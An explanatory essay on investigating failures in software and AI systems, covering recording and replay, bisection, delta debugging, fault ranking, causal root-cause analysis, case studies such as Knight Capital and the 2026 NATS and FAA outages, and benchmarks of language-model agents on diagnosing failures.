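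The comparison with aviation is only partly convincing. A flight recorder stores quantities with agreed meanings, such as altitude and engine speed, so an investigator can read the cause of some accidents almost directly from it. Most of the numbers inside a large model have no agreed meaning. Recording them is still valuable because an investigator can then repeat the model's decision and experiment on it, but can learn little from reading the recording alone.

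### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Storage cost is a serious objection to saving all of a vehicle's input. Eight cameras that each take 30 uncompressed high-definition pictures a second produce about 1.5 gigabytes a second, or 5.4 terabytes an hour, and no operator is likely to keep all of that. A trading model that receives 200 numbers once a second takes in only about 37 megabytes over a full trading day, which costs very little to store. The model's weights may be large, but a firm needs only one copy of each version. To record which version made each decision, it can log a fingerprint of the weights file, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if anything in the file changes.

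Vehicle operators can keep the last minute of data in a buffer, about 90 gigabytes in this example, and save it permanently when something goes wrong, but only if the software detects the problem. Collisions are easy to detect, but software that fails to recognise a stopped school bus will not detect that error. Operators can reduce this problem by also saving the buffer after hard braking, a call to remote assistance, or conflicting readings from two sensors. Complaints from the public usually come too late for a one-minute buffer, so operators should also keep smaller records, such as lists of detected objects, for weeks.

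The CAT has cost far more than forecast. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges and FINRA initially approved a budget of more than $248 million for 2025, then about $156 million for 2026 after a round of savings. One cause was the volume of data, which reached 154 trillion events in 2024. Much of the dispute, though, is about who pays. The securities industry association SIFMA has complained for years about cost overruns, but its *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* calls for funding the CAT publicly through the SEC's budget, not abolishing it. Some of the savings also deprived investigators of evidence, such as options market makers' quotes older than six months.

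Privacy objections have changed several of these records. The CAT no longer holds customers' names, addresses or birth dates. Brokers convert a customer's social security number into a code, and a separate system converts that code into another, so regulators can follow one person's trades across brokers without knowing who the person is. If they need the name, they have to ask the broker. The SEC acknowledges that a foreign customer may have several codes, which makes that person's trading harder to trace. EU law bars a car's event data recorder from storing anything that identifies the car or its owner. These measures protect privacy and do little to hinder an engineer, who needs to know what a program did but rarely whose money or car was involved.

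Camera footage is harder to make anonymous, because blurring a face changes the input that the investigator wants to run again. Short retention and restricted access work better. ICAO takes the same approach to sound recorded at controllers' desks. It requires control centres to keep the recordings for at least 24 hours, so they can erase most private conversation after a day.

Trade secrecy is the weakest of the three objections to keeping records, because a company can save its weights without publishing them. It can give a regulator the fingerprint of each version when it enters service, and show the weights only to investigators who have agreed to keep them confidential. The investigators can then recompute the fingerprint to check that nobody has altered the weights. The vehicle or trading system must also log the fingerprint with each decision, because otherwise the company could hand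 over a genuine version that was not the one in use.

Secrecy is a stronger reason to limit who may read the records, because competitors could copy a model from its weights and criminals could search it for weaknesses. But confidential access prevents outside engineers from checking the investigators' conclusions. An accident board can partly make up for this by publishing the failing input, the model's output and the test results, which other engineers can examine without the weights.

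## Making the failure happen again

Engineers with good records can try to reproduce the failure, and a successful rerun is the strongest evidence they can get of a technical cause. An explanation drawn only from logs can fit every entry and still be wrong, because the engineers wrote it after seeing the entries. A rerun can show that the explanation is wrong. If engineers believe that a certain message stops a program, they can send that message to a copy of the program. If the copy keeps running, they have to look for another cause.

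A rerun that fails in the same way shows that the chosen conditions are enough to produce the failure, but it does not prove that those conditions were present on the day, since a different fault may stop the same program. Engineers therefore also check whether details match, such as the error message, the order of events and the delays between them. Then they repeat the test without the suspected factor. If the failure no longer occurs, the factor passes the but-for test.

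What the engineers have to copy depends on the kind of failure, and some failures belong in more than one row of this table.

| The failure depends on | Typical sign | What the test has to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Input | It returns whenever the same message or picture does | The exact input, software version and settings |
| Timing | The same input usually works | The order and spacing of events as well |
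| Load | Each device works alone or on a quiet day | The volume of traffic, and equipment that it can overload |

### How many trials it takes

Engineers who do not know what set off a failure can only run many trials and wait for it to return. Suppose that each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* trials all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have 95% confidence of seeing at least one failure, engineers need that chance to be 5% or less:

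(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the number of trials is about 3/*p*.

| Chance of failure per trial | Trials needed (exact) | 3/*p* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 30 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 15 million | 44.9 million | 45 million |

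The last row is the flight plan that stopped NATS's converter in August 2023. The converter had handled about 15 million plans in five years, or three million a year, so 45 million plans amount to 15 years of traffic. A simulator that processed 100 plans a second could run them in a little over five days, but it would need 45 million realistic plans that all differ. Running the 15 million old plans three times would not help, because when a failure depends only on the input, the same plan gives the same result every time.

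The figure of one in 15 million is also very uncertain, because it comes from a single failure. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 3 million to one in 600 million, which would put the number of plans needed between about 8 million and 1.8 billion. Saving the input is valuable mainly because engineers who have the plan itself need only one trial instead of millions.

### Timing: the UK failure of 8 September 2026

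The flight-data failure at NATS depended on precise timing as well as a particular input. According to Airways Magazine's *NATS Traces September 8 UK Air Traffic Failure to Millisecond Software Defect*, a higher-priority message had to interrupt the request for an aircraft's identification code (squawk code) within a window of about one millisecond. NATS said that no civil or military operator had done anything wrong.

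Programs often pause one task for a more urgent one, which can cause errors. In an invented example, a program finds that code 4521 is free, but an urgent message interrupts it before it marks the code as taken. While handling the message, the program gives 4521 to another flight. If it then resumes the first task without checking the list again, two flights get the same code. An interruption just after the program had marked the code would have done no harm. The NATS defect may differ in detail, but it also left the system exposed only briefly.

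The corruption then spread through later updates without any further coincidence. The system supplies data to the London centre, several airports and some control centres outside NATS. The Cyber Monitoring Centre found that corrupted data first appeared at 10 a.m. and that all UK departures stopped at 12:45, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NATS Air Traffic Control Failure Cost UK Economy £33m*.

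Recognising the scale of the problem may have taken that long because the first symptoms were small. A few wrong records look like separate minor errors, and controllers with working radar and radio can correct them by hand. The safeguard that cut the London centre's connection responded to a significant error, so it gave no warning while the errors were still minor. A rerun has to start from a point before 10 a.m., when the records were still correct.

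The published times conflict. The Centre says the connection was lost at 1:32 p.m. and a major incident was declared afterwards, but NATS's chief executive told officials at 1:25 p.m. that a major incident was under way. The Centre's time for the loss may be an hour late, perhaps because someone converted to British Summer Time twice. That would move the loss to 12:32, shortly before departures stopped, but this is a guess. Engineers could test it by triggering the fault in a copy of the system, feeding in the day's recorded traffic and measuring how long the connection lasts.

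Random testing is a poor way to find such a fault. Suppose the right kind of urgent message arrives once an hour on average. The chance that it arrives during a given request's one-millisecond window is 0.001 seconds divided by 3,600 seconds, or one in 3.6 million. By the 3/*p* rule, engineers would need about 11 million requests. If they suspect an interruption, they can cause one deliberately instead. For a request that takes 100 milliseconds to process, they can send the urgent message half a millisecond after the request starts, then send it half a millisecond later on each new attempt. After 200 attempts, they have covered the whole request in steps narrower than the window.

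This only works if the test machine runs at the original speed. On a computer ten times as fast, the window might shrink to a tenth of a millisecond, and the half-millisecond steps could miss it. Each added line of logging slows the program and can move the interruption out of the window, so a timing failure sometimes vanishes when engineers try to observe it. A simulated processor avoids this problem because engineers can stop its clock between any two instructions.

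NATS's preliminary report identifies the defect but leaves the root causes and the company's response to the full report, which was due by mid-November. That report should explain why testing never found the defect and why no check caught the bad data before it spread. The Civil Aviation Authority has asked airlines and airports for evidence for its own review, according to CAPA's *UK CAA calls for airline, airport input on Sep-2026 technical incident*. It plans an initial report by the end of January 2027 and a final one by 8 March. The review will also consider a separate disruption at NATS's Prestwick centre on 21 September, according to CAPA's *UK NATS publishes report on Prestwick centre technical issue in Sep-2026*. NATS attributed that disruption to a local network fault.

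### Load: the US ground stop of 13 November 2026

The US failure happened only when there were enough connection attempts. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reported that old equipment on the FAA's telecommunications network became unstable when it received 1,000 attempts every four to five seconds. That is 200 to 250 a second, which Tom's Hardware's *Two HPE Juniper network routers grounded all US flights on Friday* described as a minor load for a modern network.

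Failures caused by load often occur only above a threshold. Suppose an old router can answer 200 requests a second. It keeps up at 190 a second, but at 250 the queue grows by 50 every second. After one minute, 3,000 requests are waiting and each new one waits 15 seconds. If the senders repeat unanswered requests, the rate rises further. A laboratory test at three-quarters of the real load would stay below the threshold and would not reproduce the failure.

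FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports the FAA's account, which Administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress on 1 December. An L3Harris technician tried to install a new device at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October but could not finish, and he had trouble again when he returned on 13 November. He did not know that the main fibre-optic line had a fault, which kept the device from configuring itself properly. He forced the installation through, and the device sent a flood of signals over the backup copper line into the wider network.

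A second device began flooding the network from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where L3Harris had installed it about three weeks earlier. Radar and radio became intermittent at 17 of the FAA's 22 high-altitude control centres. The trouble affected both primary and backup lines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026). The network stabilised after L3Harris blocked both sites.

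The FAA had tested the new devices for a year, and 68 earlier installations had caused no trouble, according to Cyprus Mail's *Root cause of US aviation shutdown not yet determined, Duffy says* (2026). The 3/*p* rule, used in reverse, shows that this record gave little reassurance. After *n* trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 4.4% for 68 installations. FedScoop puts the planned total at more than 3,600 devices, so the clean record was compatible with up to about 160 bad installations. This estimate assumes that all sites are alike, but a site with a faulty fibre line differs from the others.

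### What the laboratory could settle

Engineers took the two devices to an L3Harris laboratory in Florida, where the FAA, the FBI and Cisco, which made the older routers, attended the tests. Four days after the ground stop, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said they had recreated what happened in El Dorado but still lacked clarity about the root cause. Both can be true because engineers can reproduce the flood by copying every condition at the site without learning which of those conditions are necessary.

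Bedford later said that three elements had combined at exactly the same time. Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country* lists three problems that may be the ones he meant: the faulty fibre line, the copper backup, and a broadcasting setting that was on by default. Each can be present or absent, so there are eight combinations to test. If the flood appears only when all three are present, each passes the but-for test. The faulty line was in El Dorado, though, so it does not by itself explain the flood from Amarillo. Engineers would also have to test whether a flood from one device can set off a flood from another.

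The explanation that the setting caused the failure has some independent support. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, citing people close to the investigation, reported that engineers had reproduced the failure and found that an overlooked setting on the new device disrupted its communication with the old routers. The companies and the FAA still explain the failure differently. The device came from Juniper Networks, part of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, gives HPE's position. Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* gives Cisco's, drawing on an internal Cisco report.

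| Party | Its account | Who would have to change something |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | Bad installation and configuration, which exposed a design flaw in the network | L3Harris, and the FAA in its oversight |
| L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and a change from copper to fibre made this worse | A router maker, through a software change |
| HPE | The device did what L3Harris had configured it to do | Not HPE |
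| Cisco | L3Harris put devices with the broadcasting feature at the edge of the network, where they did not belong | L3Harris |

In each account, someone else should bear the cost of a remedy, apart from the FAA's partial admission about oversight. HPE said it was not the router maker that L3Harris had asked for new software, and Hindustan Times reported that the request went to Cisco.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In the laboratory, switching off the broadcasting feature might stop the flood, and so might putting new software on the old routers. If each change works on its own, the flood needed both the broadcasting feature and the old software. Laboratory tests cannot then determine whether L3Harris should have changed the setting or Cisco should have built a router that tolerated it. That depends on the manuals, the contract and what each company knew.

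On 2 December Duffy told a Senate subcommittee that L3Harris had refused to hand over the logs, saying "I can't get the logs because they own it". L3Harris replied that the FAA had had full access and had reviewed them at its headquarters since 14 November, according to BNN Bloomberg's *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026). Both statements could be true if L3Harris let officials read the logs but not take copies.

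Engineers can check a date or an error message by reading a log, but to rerun the failure they need a copy, so that they can send the recorded traffic through test equipment at its original pace. The logs should also show when the technician forced the installation and when Amarillo started flooding. Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris. A contract that gave the FAA copies of all logs after a failure would have avoided this argument.

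### Clearing a suspect: SMART

Three days before the ground stop, the FAA had put SMART, its machine-learning tool for forecasting congestion and suggesting routes, into use nationwide. A new AI system and a national failure in the same week made an obvious pair, and Bedford told reporters that speculation about AI was unfounded. His denial is weak evidence by itself, because the FAA had an interest in protecting its new tool. Other evidence supports him:

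- The network stabilised when L3Harris blocked El Dorado and Amarillo. If SMART had been sending the flood from somewhere else, blocking two remote sites would not have stopped it.
- The trouble began soon after the technician switched on the new device. SMART had been in nationwide use for three days by then.
- Engineers recreated the El Dorado failure in a laboratory for network equipment. If SMART was not connected there, which seems likely, the failure can happen without it.
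- The mechanism does not fit. A bad forecast from SMART could send too many aircraft through one area, but it would not make a radio site in Arkansas send out connection attempts.

The laboratory result is potentially the most useful, because only it could show that SMART was unnecessary for the failure. Blocking the two sites shows that they were needed, but a second factor could also have been needed. For example, SMART might have added enough ordinary traffic to bring the old equipment closer to its limit. Engineers could check this by comparing the network's traffic before and after SMART went nationwide. If the increase was tiny compared with 200 connection attempts a second, they could rule out that role too. On the evidence so far, SMART very probably played no part.

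The same reasoning also helps identify a learned component that is at fault. If the failure continues with the component disconnected, something else can cause it. If the failure stops, the component or its connection contributed to it, and the engineers still have to find out how.

### Replaying a learned component

A trained model sometimes gives different outputs for the same input, even when its weights haven't changed. Rounding is one reason. If a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits, but they split a model's sums among many small units, and the order of addition can vary from run to run and with how many other requests a shared server is handling at the time.

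Such differences are usually tiny and matter mainly when a score is close to a threshold. Timing inside a vehicle can cause larger ones. The planner normally uses the latest camera result, and on a busy computer that may be one picture older than in the original run. At 30 pictures a second and 15 metres a second, the vehicle travels half a metre between pictures. Engineers can avoid this by logging which picture the planner used and supplying the same one in the replay.

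Some components use random numbers on purpose. For example, a planner may generate candidate paths at random and choose the best. If it picks a dangerous path in one run out of 20, engineers need about 60 replays to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once. At the same confidence level, ten safe replays would rule out only failure rates above about 26%. Fixing the random seed makes every replay identical, but unless engineers use the seed from the original failure, they may keep repeating a run that happened to go well. If they don't have that seed, they should run many replays with different seeds and report how often the component fails.

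Companies also update models after a failure, sometimes before anyone has finished investigating. An engineer who has both versions can run the recorded input through each.

| Version in use at the time | Current version | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | The fault is probably still in service |
| Fails | Works | An update changed the result for this input, but similar inputs may still fail |
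| Works | Works or fails | The replay probably lacks something that was present on the day |

In the case described in the last row, engineers should check the records again before they rule out the model as the cause. The records may be missing a map, a camera's calibration or a list of traded securities that someone has since updated. If the model runs on an outside supplier's server, the old version may no longer exist, in which case engineers can test only the newer one.

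A recording also stops being accurate once the software acts differently from how it did in the original run. Suppose a car drove into an obstacle at constant speed, and in the replay an improved model brakes at 6 metres per second squared. After one second of braking, the simulated car is 3 metres behind the place where the camera took the recorded picture, and after two seconds it is 12 metres behind. The replay can show that the new model issues a brake command, but not whether the car would have stopped in time.

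To test whether new software would have avoided the failure, engineers need a simulator that generates new camera images and moves the other vehicles. The images can mislead because a model may respond to an artificial texture that no real camera would record. The vehicles can mislead too. A simulated car that follows its recorded path will drive through a vehicle that now brakes in front of it, and a car programmed to react will do so only as its programmer assumed a driver would. Before changing anything, engineers should run the original software in the simulator and check that it fails as it did on the road. If it does not, a safe result with the new software is very little evidence that the change would have prevented the failure.

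Trading firms have the same difficulty when they rerun a program on recorded prices. If the program sold heavily on the day of the failure, the recorded fall in price includes the effect of its sales. If the firm then tests a corrected version that sells nothing, the price in the replay still falls, although without the original sales it might hardly have moved.

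## Finding the faulty part in a chain of components

Once engineers can reproduce a failure, they can use it as a test to narrow the search to one component, one version or one line of input. If they can't rerun the failure, they can still compare records of failed runs with records of successful ones.

### Comparing data at each boundary

Suppose a trading program should buy 100,000 shares but sends orders for 200,000. The instruction passes through 16 components on its way to the exchange, and each one logs what it passes on. Engineers first check the eighth component's log. If it shows 100,000, the mistake happened later, and if it shows 200,000, the mistake happened there or earlier. Each check halves the number of components that could be at fault, so four checks find the one that changed the figure.

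To find the faulty part, engineers have to know what correct data looks like at each boundary between components. Sometimes a simple rule is enough, such as that the small orders should add up to the large one, or that a flight should leave UK airspace after it enters. Where there is no such rule, engineers can run the same input through an older version that worked and compare the results. Learned components, such as a camera model, have no specification to check against, so somebody has to look at the picture and judge whether the model's score makes sense.

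Halving also works only if data flows in one direction. In the UK failure of September 2026, corrupted records passed into later updates, so a component could receive bad data that it had helped to produce. In such a loop, engineers should look for the wrong record with the earliest time stamp. They should also compare times at each boundary, because correct data can cause a failure if it arrives late.

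### Comparing machines and versions

When one machine fails and a supposedly identical one works, engineers can compare the fingerprints of their program files and then their settings. A script does this in seconds, but it lists harmless differences too, such as machine names. If 64 settings still differ, engineers can copy half of them from the working machine to the failing one and test again. If a single setting is responsible, halving the remaining candidates after each test will find it in six tests.

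This comparison won't reveal the fault when both machines have it, as NATS's two converters did in August 2023. It can also miss a difference in the machines' surroundings. If the 68 devices L3Harris had already installed used the same broadcasting setting as the one in El Dorado, comparing settings would have revealed nothing, because the faulty fibre line was outside the device.

Engineers can search a program's history by bisection, testing the middle version and discarding half of the remaining candidates each time. Suppose the first faulty version is one of 1,024. If version 512 fails, the fault first appeared in that version or an earlier one, which leaves 512 candidates. The next test leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one. Doubling the number of versions adds one test.

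If a faulty version happens to pass, the search continues in the wrong half. When a faulty version fails in only one run out of ten, 29 runs expose it 95% of the time. But the search may have to test ten faulty versions, and the chance of catching all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With 51 runs per version, that chance rises to about 95%.

Bisection also assumes that a fault remains once it appears. But a model that a firm retrains every night might fail on a given input on Monday, handle it on Tuesday and fail again on Wednesday. Even if engineers find the first model that failed, they have no changed line of code to read, since retraining may have altered nearly every weight. They can only compare the data and settings used to train that model with those used for the one before it.

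### Shrinking a failing input

A failing input may contain thousands of elements, of which only a few matter. The computer scientist Andreas Zeller, in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, describes delta debugging, an automatic way to remove the rest:

1. Split the input into two halves and test each alone. If one half fails, keep it and start again.
2. If neither fails, leave out one part at a time and test what remains. If it still fails, discard the part that was left out.
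3. If no part can go, split the input into twice as many parts and repeat.
4. Stop when removing any single element makes the failure disappear.

In one of Zeller's examples the input has eight elements, and the program fails only if elements 1, 7 and 8 are all present.

| Elements left | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Each half alone, then each quarter alone | No failure |
| 1 to 8 | Leave out 3 and 4 | Fails, so discard them |
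| 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Leave out 5 and 6 | Fails, so discard them |
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | Leave out 2 | Fails, so discard it |
| 1, 7, 8 | Leave out any one | No failure, so stop |

The full search takes 19 different tests, while testing every possible selection of elements would take 254. For an input of *n* elements, the method needs at most 2 log₂ *n* tests if one element causes the failure by itself, and *n*² + 3*n* in the worst case. A queue of 64 messages would therefore take at most 12 tests if a single message caused the failure, but could take up to 4,288 if a combination of messages did.

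Zeller tried the method on the Mozilla web browser, which crashed when a user printed a certain page. The method cut the page from 896 lines to one in 57 tests and the user's 95 actions to three in another 82. The whole process took 35 minutes on a PC of the time.

A shrunken input may cause a different failure than the original input did. Zeller fed 10,000 random characters to a Unix typesetting program and then shrank the input. Three characters were left when any crash counted as a failure, but 393 were left when the program had to crash at the same place as before. The test should therefore check where and how the program fails, as well as whether it fails.

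Shrinking only removes elements, so it cannot show that a failure depends on something missing. The French Bee flight plan stopped NATS's converter partly because the filed route left out two waypoints. Zeller's more general version, meant for such cases, starts from one input that works and one that fails and narrows down the difference between them. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) applies the same algorithm to changes in a program's code, which helps when two changes cause a failure only in combination.

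### Ranking components by the runs they appear in

Engineers who have records of many runs can rank components by how often each one ran when the system failed and when it worked. A common measure is the Ochiai score, which comes from biology, where it measures how often two species live in the same places:

score = *f* / √(*F* × (*f* + *p*))

Here *f* and *p* are the numbers of failing and passing runs in which the component ran, and *F* is the total number of failing runs. A component that ran in every failing run and no passing run scores 1. Suppose a system has 4 failing and 96 passing runs.

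| Component | Failing runs | Passing runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 / √(4 × 2) | 0.71 |
| A | 4 | 12 | 4 / √(4 × 16) | 0.50 |
| B | 4 | 96 | 4 / √(4 × 100) | 0.20 |

C ranks first but ran in only two of the four failures, so it cannot explain the other two. There may be two separate faults, or C may be a symptom, such as an error handler that runs only after something else has gone wrong. Engineers can check whether C started before or after the first sign of trouble. They can also recalculate the scores without the two failures in which C ran. A then scores 0.38 and B scores 0.14, which makes A the better suspect for the remaining failures and possibly for all four.

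B would score 0.20 even if it contained the fault, because it runs every time. Learned components often run every time too. A camera model processes every picture, so counting the runs in which it took part doesn't help locate the fault. Engineers can instead count the runs in which its output was unusual, for example when it gave every object in view a very low score.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

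Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its SMARS program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. On 1 August 2012, SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) is the source for these details. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

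SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was filled, but this did no harm as long as nothing switched it on.

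In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. It was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight SMARS servers, and nobody checked the work. When flagged orders arrived on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled them correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled.

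Knight had received a warning before the market opened at 9:30 that morning. Starting at 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, senior staff saw large holdings build up in an account, but they could not quickly tell where the trades came from because the account collected trades from several sources. The engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. They had reason to suspect it, because the retail programme started that day. But the old version still contained Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so the seven servers began to fail like the eighth. If Knight spread flagged orders evenly among its servers, the share that went wrong rose from one in eight to all.

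The failure required both the flag and the old code. The new code handled flagged orders correctly on seven servers, and the old code had caused no such failure while the flag was off. Comparing the servers first would have shown this. Even removing the new code from one server and watching the result would have done much less harm than removing it from all seven. Disconnecting SMARS from the market was the safest step, but Knight had no clear guidance on when its engineers should do that.

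| Method | What it would have shown | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing files on the eight servers | One server had different code | Within minutes of the deployment, before 1 August |
| Reading the e-mails | SMARS was reporting an error about Power Peg | From 8:01, 89 minutes before the market opened |
| Comparing orders into and out of SMARS | SMARS was sending more than customers had ordered | Probably within seconds of the first faulty order |
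| Ranking servers by flagged orders that failed | The eighth server scored 1 until the rollback | Within minutes, if the logs named the server |
| Shrinking the input on a test copy of the old code | One flagged order was enough | Too slow on the day, useful afterwards |
| Bisecting versions of SMARS | The 2005 change had disabled the counter | Too slow on the day, useful afterwards |

All the times except those of the e-mails are estimates. Comparing the files was the best option because it didn't require a failing order. The SEC found that a simple double-check of the deployment could have revealed the missed server and prevented the failure. It also criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a control would have identified the program but not the server, unless Knight had counted orders separately for each machine.

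Bisection would have needed care because the newest version of SMARS did not have the fault. If engineers had sent a flagged order to each version, those from before the 2005 change would have stopped correctly, those between that change and the new code would have kept sending orders, and the newest would have worked. To find the 2005 change, the engineers would have had to end the search at the last version before the new code.

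### Ranking causes on a graph

When one component slows down, those that depend on it slow down too, so the most alarming measurement may be far from the cause. A causal graph, in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first directly affects the second, helps to separate causes from consequences. In *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (2019), Kailash Budhathoki and co-authors developed a method that uses such a graph.

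The method learns from normal operation how each quantity depends on those that feed into it. During a failure, it looks for quantities that are unusual even after allowing for their inputs. It scores how unusual a value is by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability of a value at least as extreme. A one-in-1,000 event scores 6.9 and a one-in-a-million event scores 13.8. Because the score depends on probability rather than units, engineers can compare delays with message counts. The method then divides the score of the quantity they care about among all the quantities upstream of it.

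This invented example uses milliseconds instead of scores. Traffic affects a router's delay, which affects how long a customer waits for confirmation. Normally the router's delay in milliseconds is a tenth of the number of requests per second, and confirmation takes 5 milliseconds more.

| Quantity | Normal | During the failure | Expected from its inputs | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (requests per second) | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
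| Router delay (ms) | 10 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Confirmation time (ms) | 15 | 65 | 65 | 0 |

Confirmation takes 50 milliseconds longer than normal. The extra traffic accounts for 10 milliseconds and the router's own behaviour for 40. The confirmation service, where customers notice the delay, accounts for none. This is a quantitative but-for test, which calculates how much of the delay would disappear if one component had behaved normally.

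Now suppose someone drew the arrow between the router and the confirmation service the wrong way round. The graph would predict a confirmation time of 25 milliseconds from the traffic, leaving 40 of the observed 65 unexplained. The router's 60 milliseconds would look like a normal consequence of slow confirmations. From the same measurements, the method would identify the confirmation service as the faulty part instead of the router. Past data may not reveal the mistake, because all three quantities rise and fall together on normal days.

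The method assumes that the graph is known and still holds during the failure, but neither is certain in practice. NATS, for example, had no up-to-date map of its systems. In the US failure of November 2026, the flood entered the wider network over a backup copper line, which a graph of normal operation might not have included. The graph also cannot contain loops, but senders that repeat unanswered requests create one. *Causal explanations of outliers in systems with lagged time-dependencies* (2026) extends the method to effects that arrive after a delay, so a loop can be drawn as a sequence in time.

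Some programs try to learn the graph from the measurements. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, tested four such algorithms on failures of an online market system. A simple rule that picked the largest anomalies put the faulty component among its top three candidates more often than any of the four. One reason is that, with one measurement a minute, a 30-minute failure provides only about 30 data points, and effects that spread within seconds look simultaneous.

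The simple rule was not reliable either. It succeeded in 64.3% of cases when the researchers specified which type of measurement to use, and in 14.3% when they did not. An engineer will therefore probably do better by drawing the graph from design documents and checking it against live connections than by relying on an algorithm to discover it.

### How well language models find causes

Researchers have also tested whether large language models can do this work. Most use agents, programs in which a model chooses what data to examine next and runs its own queries. *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collects 335 failures from a telecom database, a bank and an online market, with 68 gigabytes of logs and measurements. For each failure, the model had to identify the faulty component, the reason, the start time or a combination of these, and it scored only if every requested answer was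 correct.

In some ways the test was easier than a real investigation. Each question included the half-hour in which the failure happened and a list of possible components and reasons, and engineers had removed the cases in which the data did not reveal the cause. Even so, the best model, Claude 3.5, solved 3.9% of cases when given a sample of the data and 5.4% when given the measurements engineers had preselected as most useful. It solved 11.3% when it worked as an agent that wrote and ran its own analysis programs.

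Later diagnostic systems score higher, mainly when they are given written rules about the particular system they are diagnosing. Gopal and Krishnan tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on one part of the online market data, which contains 78 failures. A second program with access to the correct answers had analyzed the model's work on a separate installation of the same system and written rules for telling that system's faults apart. Gopal and Krishnan also report results for RCAFlow, another 2026 system, which uses DeepSeek-V3 and turns troubleshooting documents into step-by-step workflows.

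| System | Failures tested | Solved without rules | Solved with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, in Gopal and Krishnan | 78 | 11 (14%) | 28 (36%) |
| RCAFlow, as reported by Gopal and Krishnan | 335 | 40 (12%) | 130 (39%) |

The model in the first row also followed a fixed five-step procedure, which seems to have hurt its results overall. Without the rules or the procedure, it solved 22 cases instead of 11, although this difference could be due to chance. Much of the damage seems to have come from an instruction to favour whichever anomaly started first, a rule of thumb that human investigators also use. The rule is unreliable when measurements are a minute apart.

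LLM Stats' *OpenRCA*, a page that collects benchmark scores, lists 34.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 but does not describe how the model was set up. Newer models may do better. An average can also mislead an engineer choosing a tool, because the method with the best overall score may not be the best for a particular system (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026, *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*).

A correct answer may also rest on poor reasoning. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) examined 5,000 investigations by agents and found that in many of them the agent named the right component without working out how the fault had spread. In failed investigations, the agent more often strayed from the affected components or ignored decisive evidence it had already found. A tool designed to catch such mistakes improved accuracy in all 14 set-ups tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. *DataTrace* (2026)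 cites a similar result for agents that repair software, in which up to 23.2% of successful repairs came from chaotic or unchecked work.

Agents also fail, and the cause is hard to find when several of them work together. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 teams of agents. They defined the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours identifying these errors, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. The researchers then asked a language model, GPT-4o, to identify the agent and the step responsible. The table averages the results over both types of team, with and without the correct answer to the original task.

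| How the model read the log | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| By repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Halving did poorly because the model only read each half and judged which one contained the mistake, whereas a programmer who bisects versions runs the program each time. A log of 128 steps needs seven halvings, so a model that picks the right half 80% of the time would get all seven right only 21% of the time. Scores for finding the right step fell to nearly zero on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

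*CausalFlow* (2026) replaces this reading with experiments. It changes one step of a failed run, reruns everything after it, and checks whether the agent now succeeds. This is closer to how engineers use replay, and it repaired a substantial share of failed runs on four sets of tasks, including mathematics and web searches. The method requires a task that can be repeated safely, and trading on a live market cannot be.

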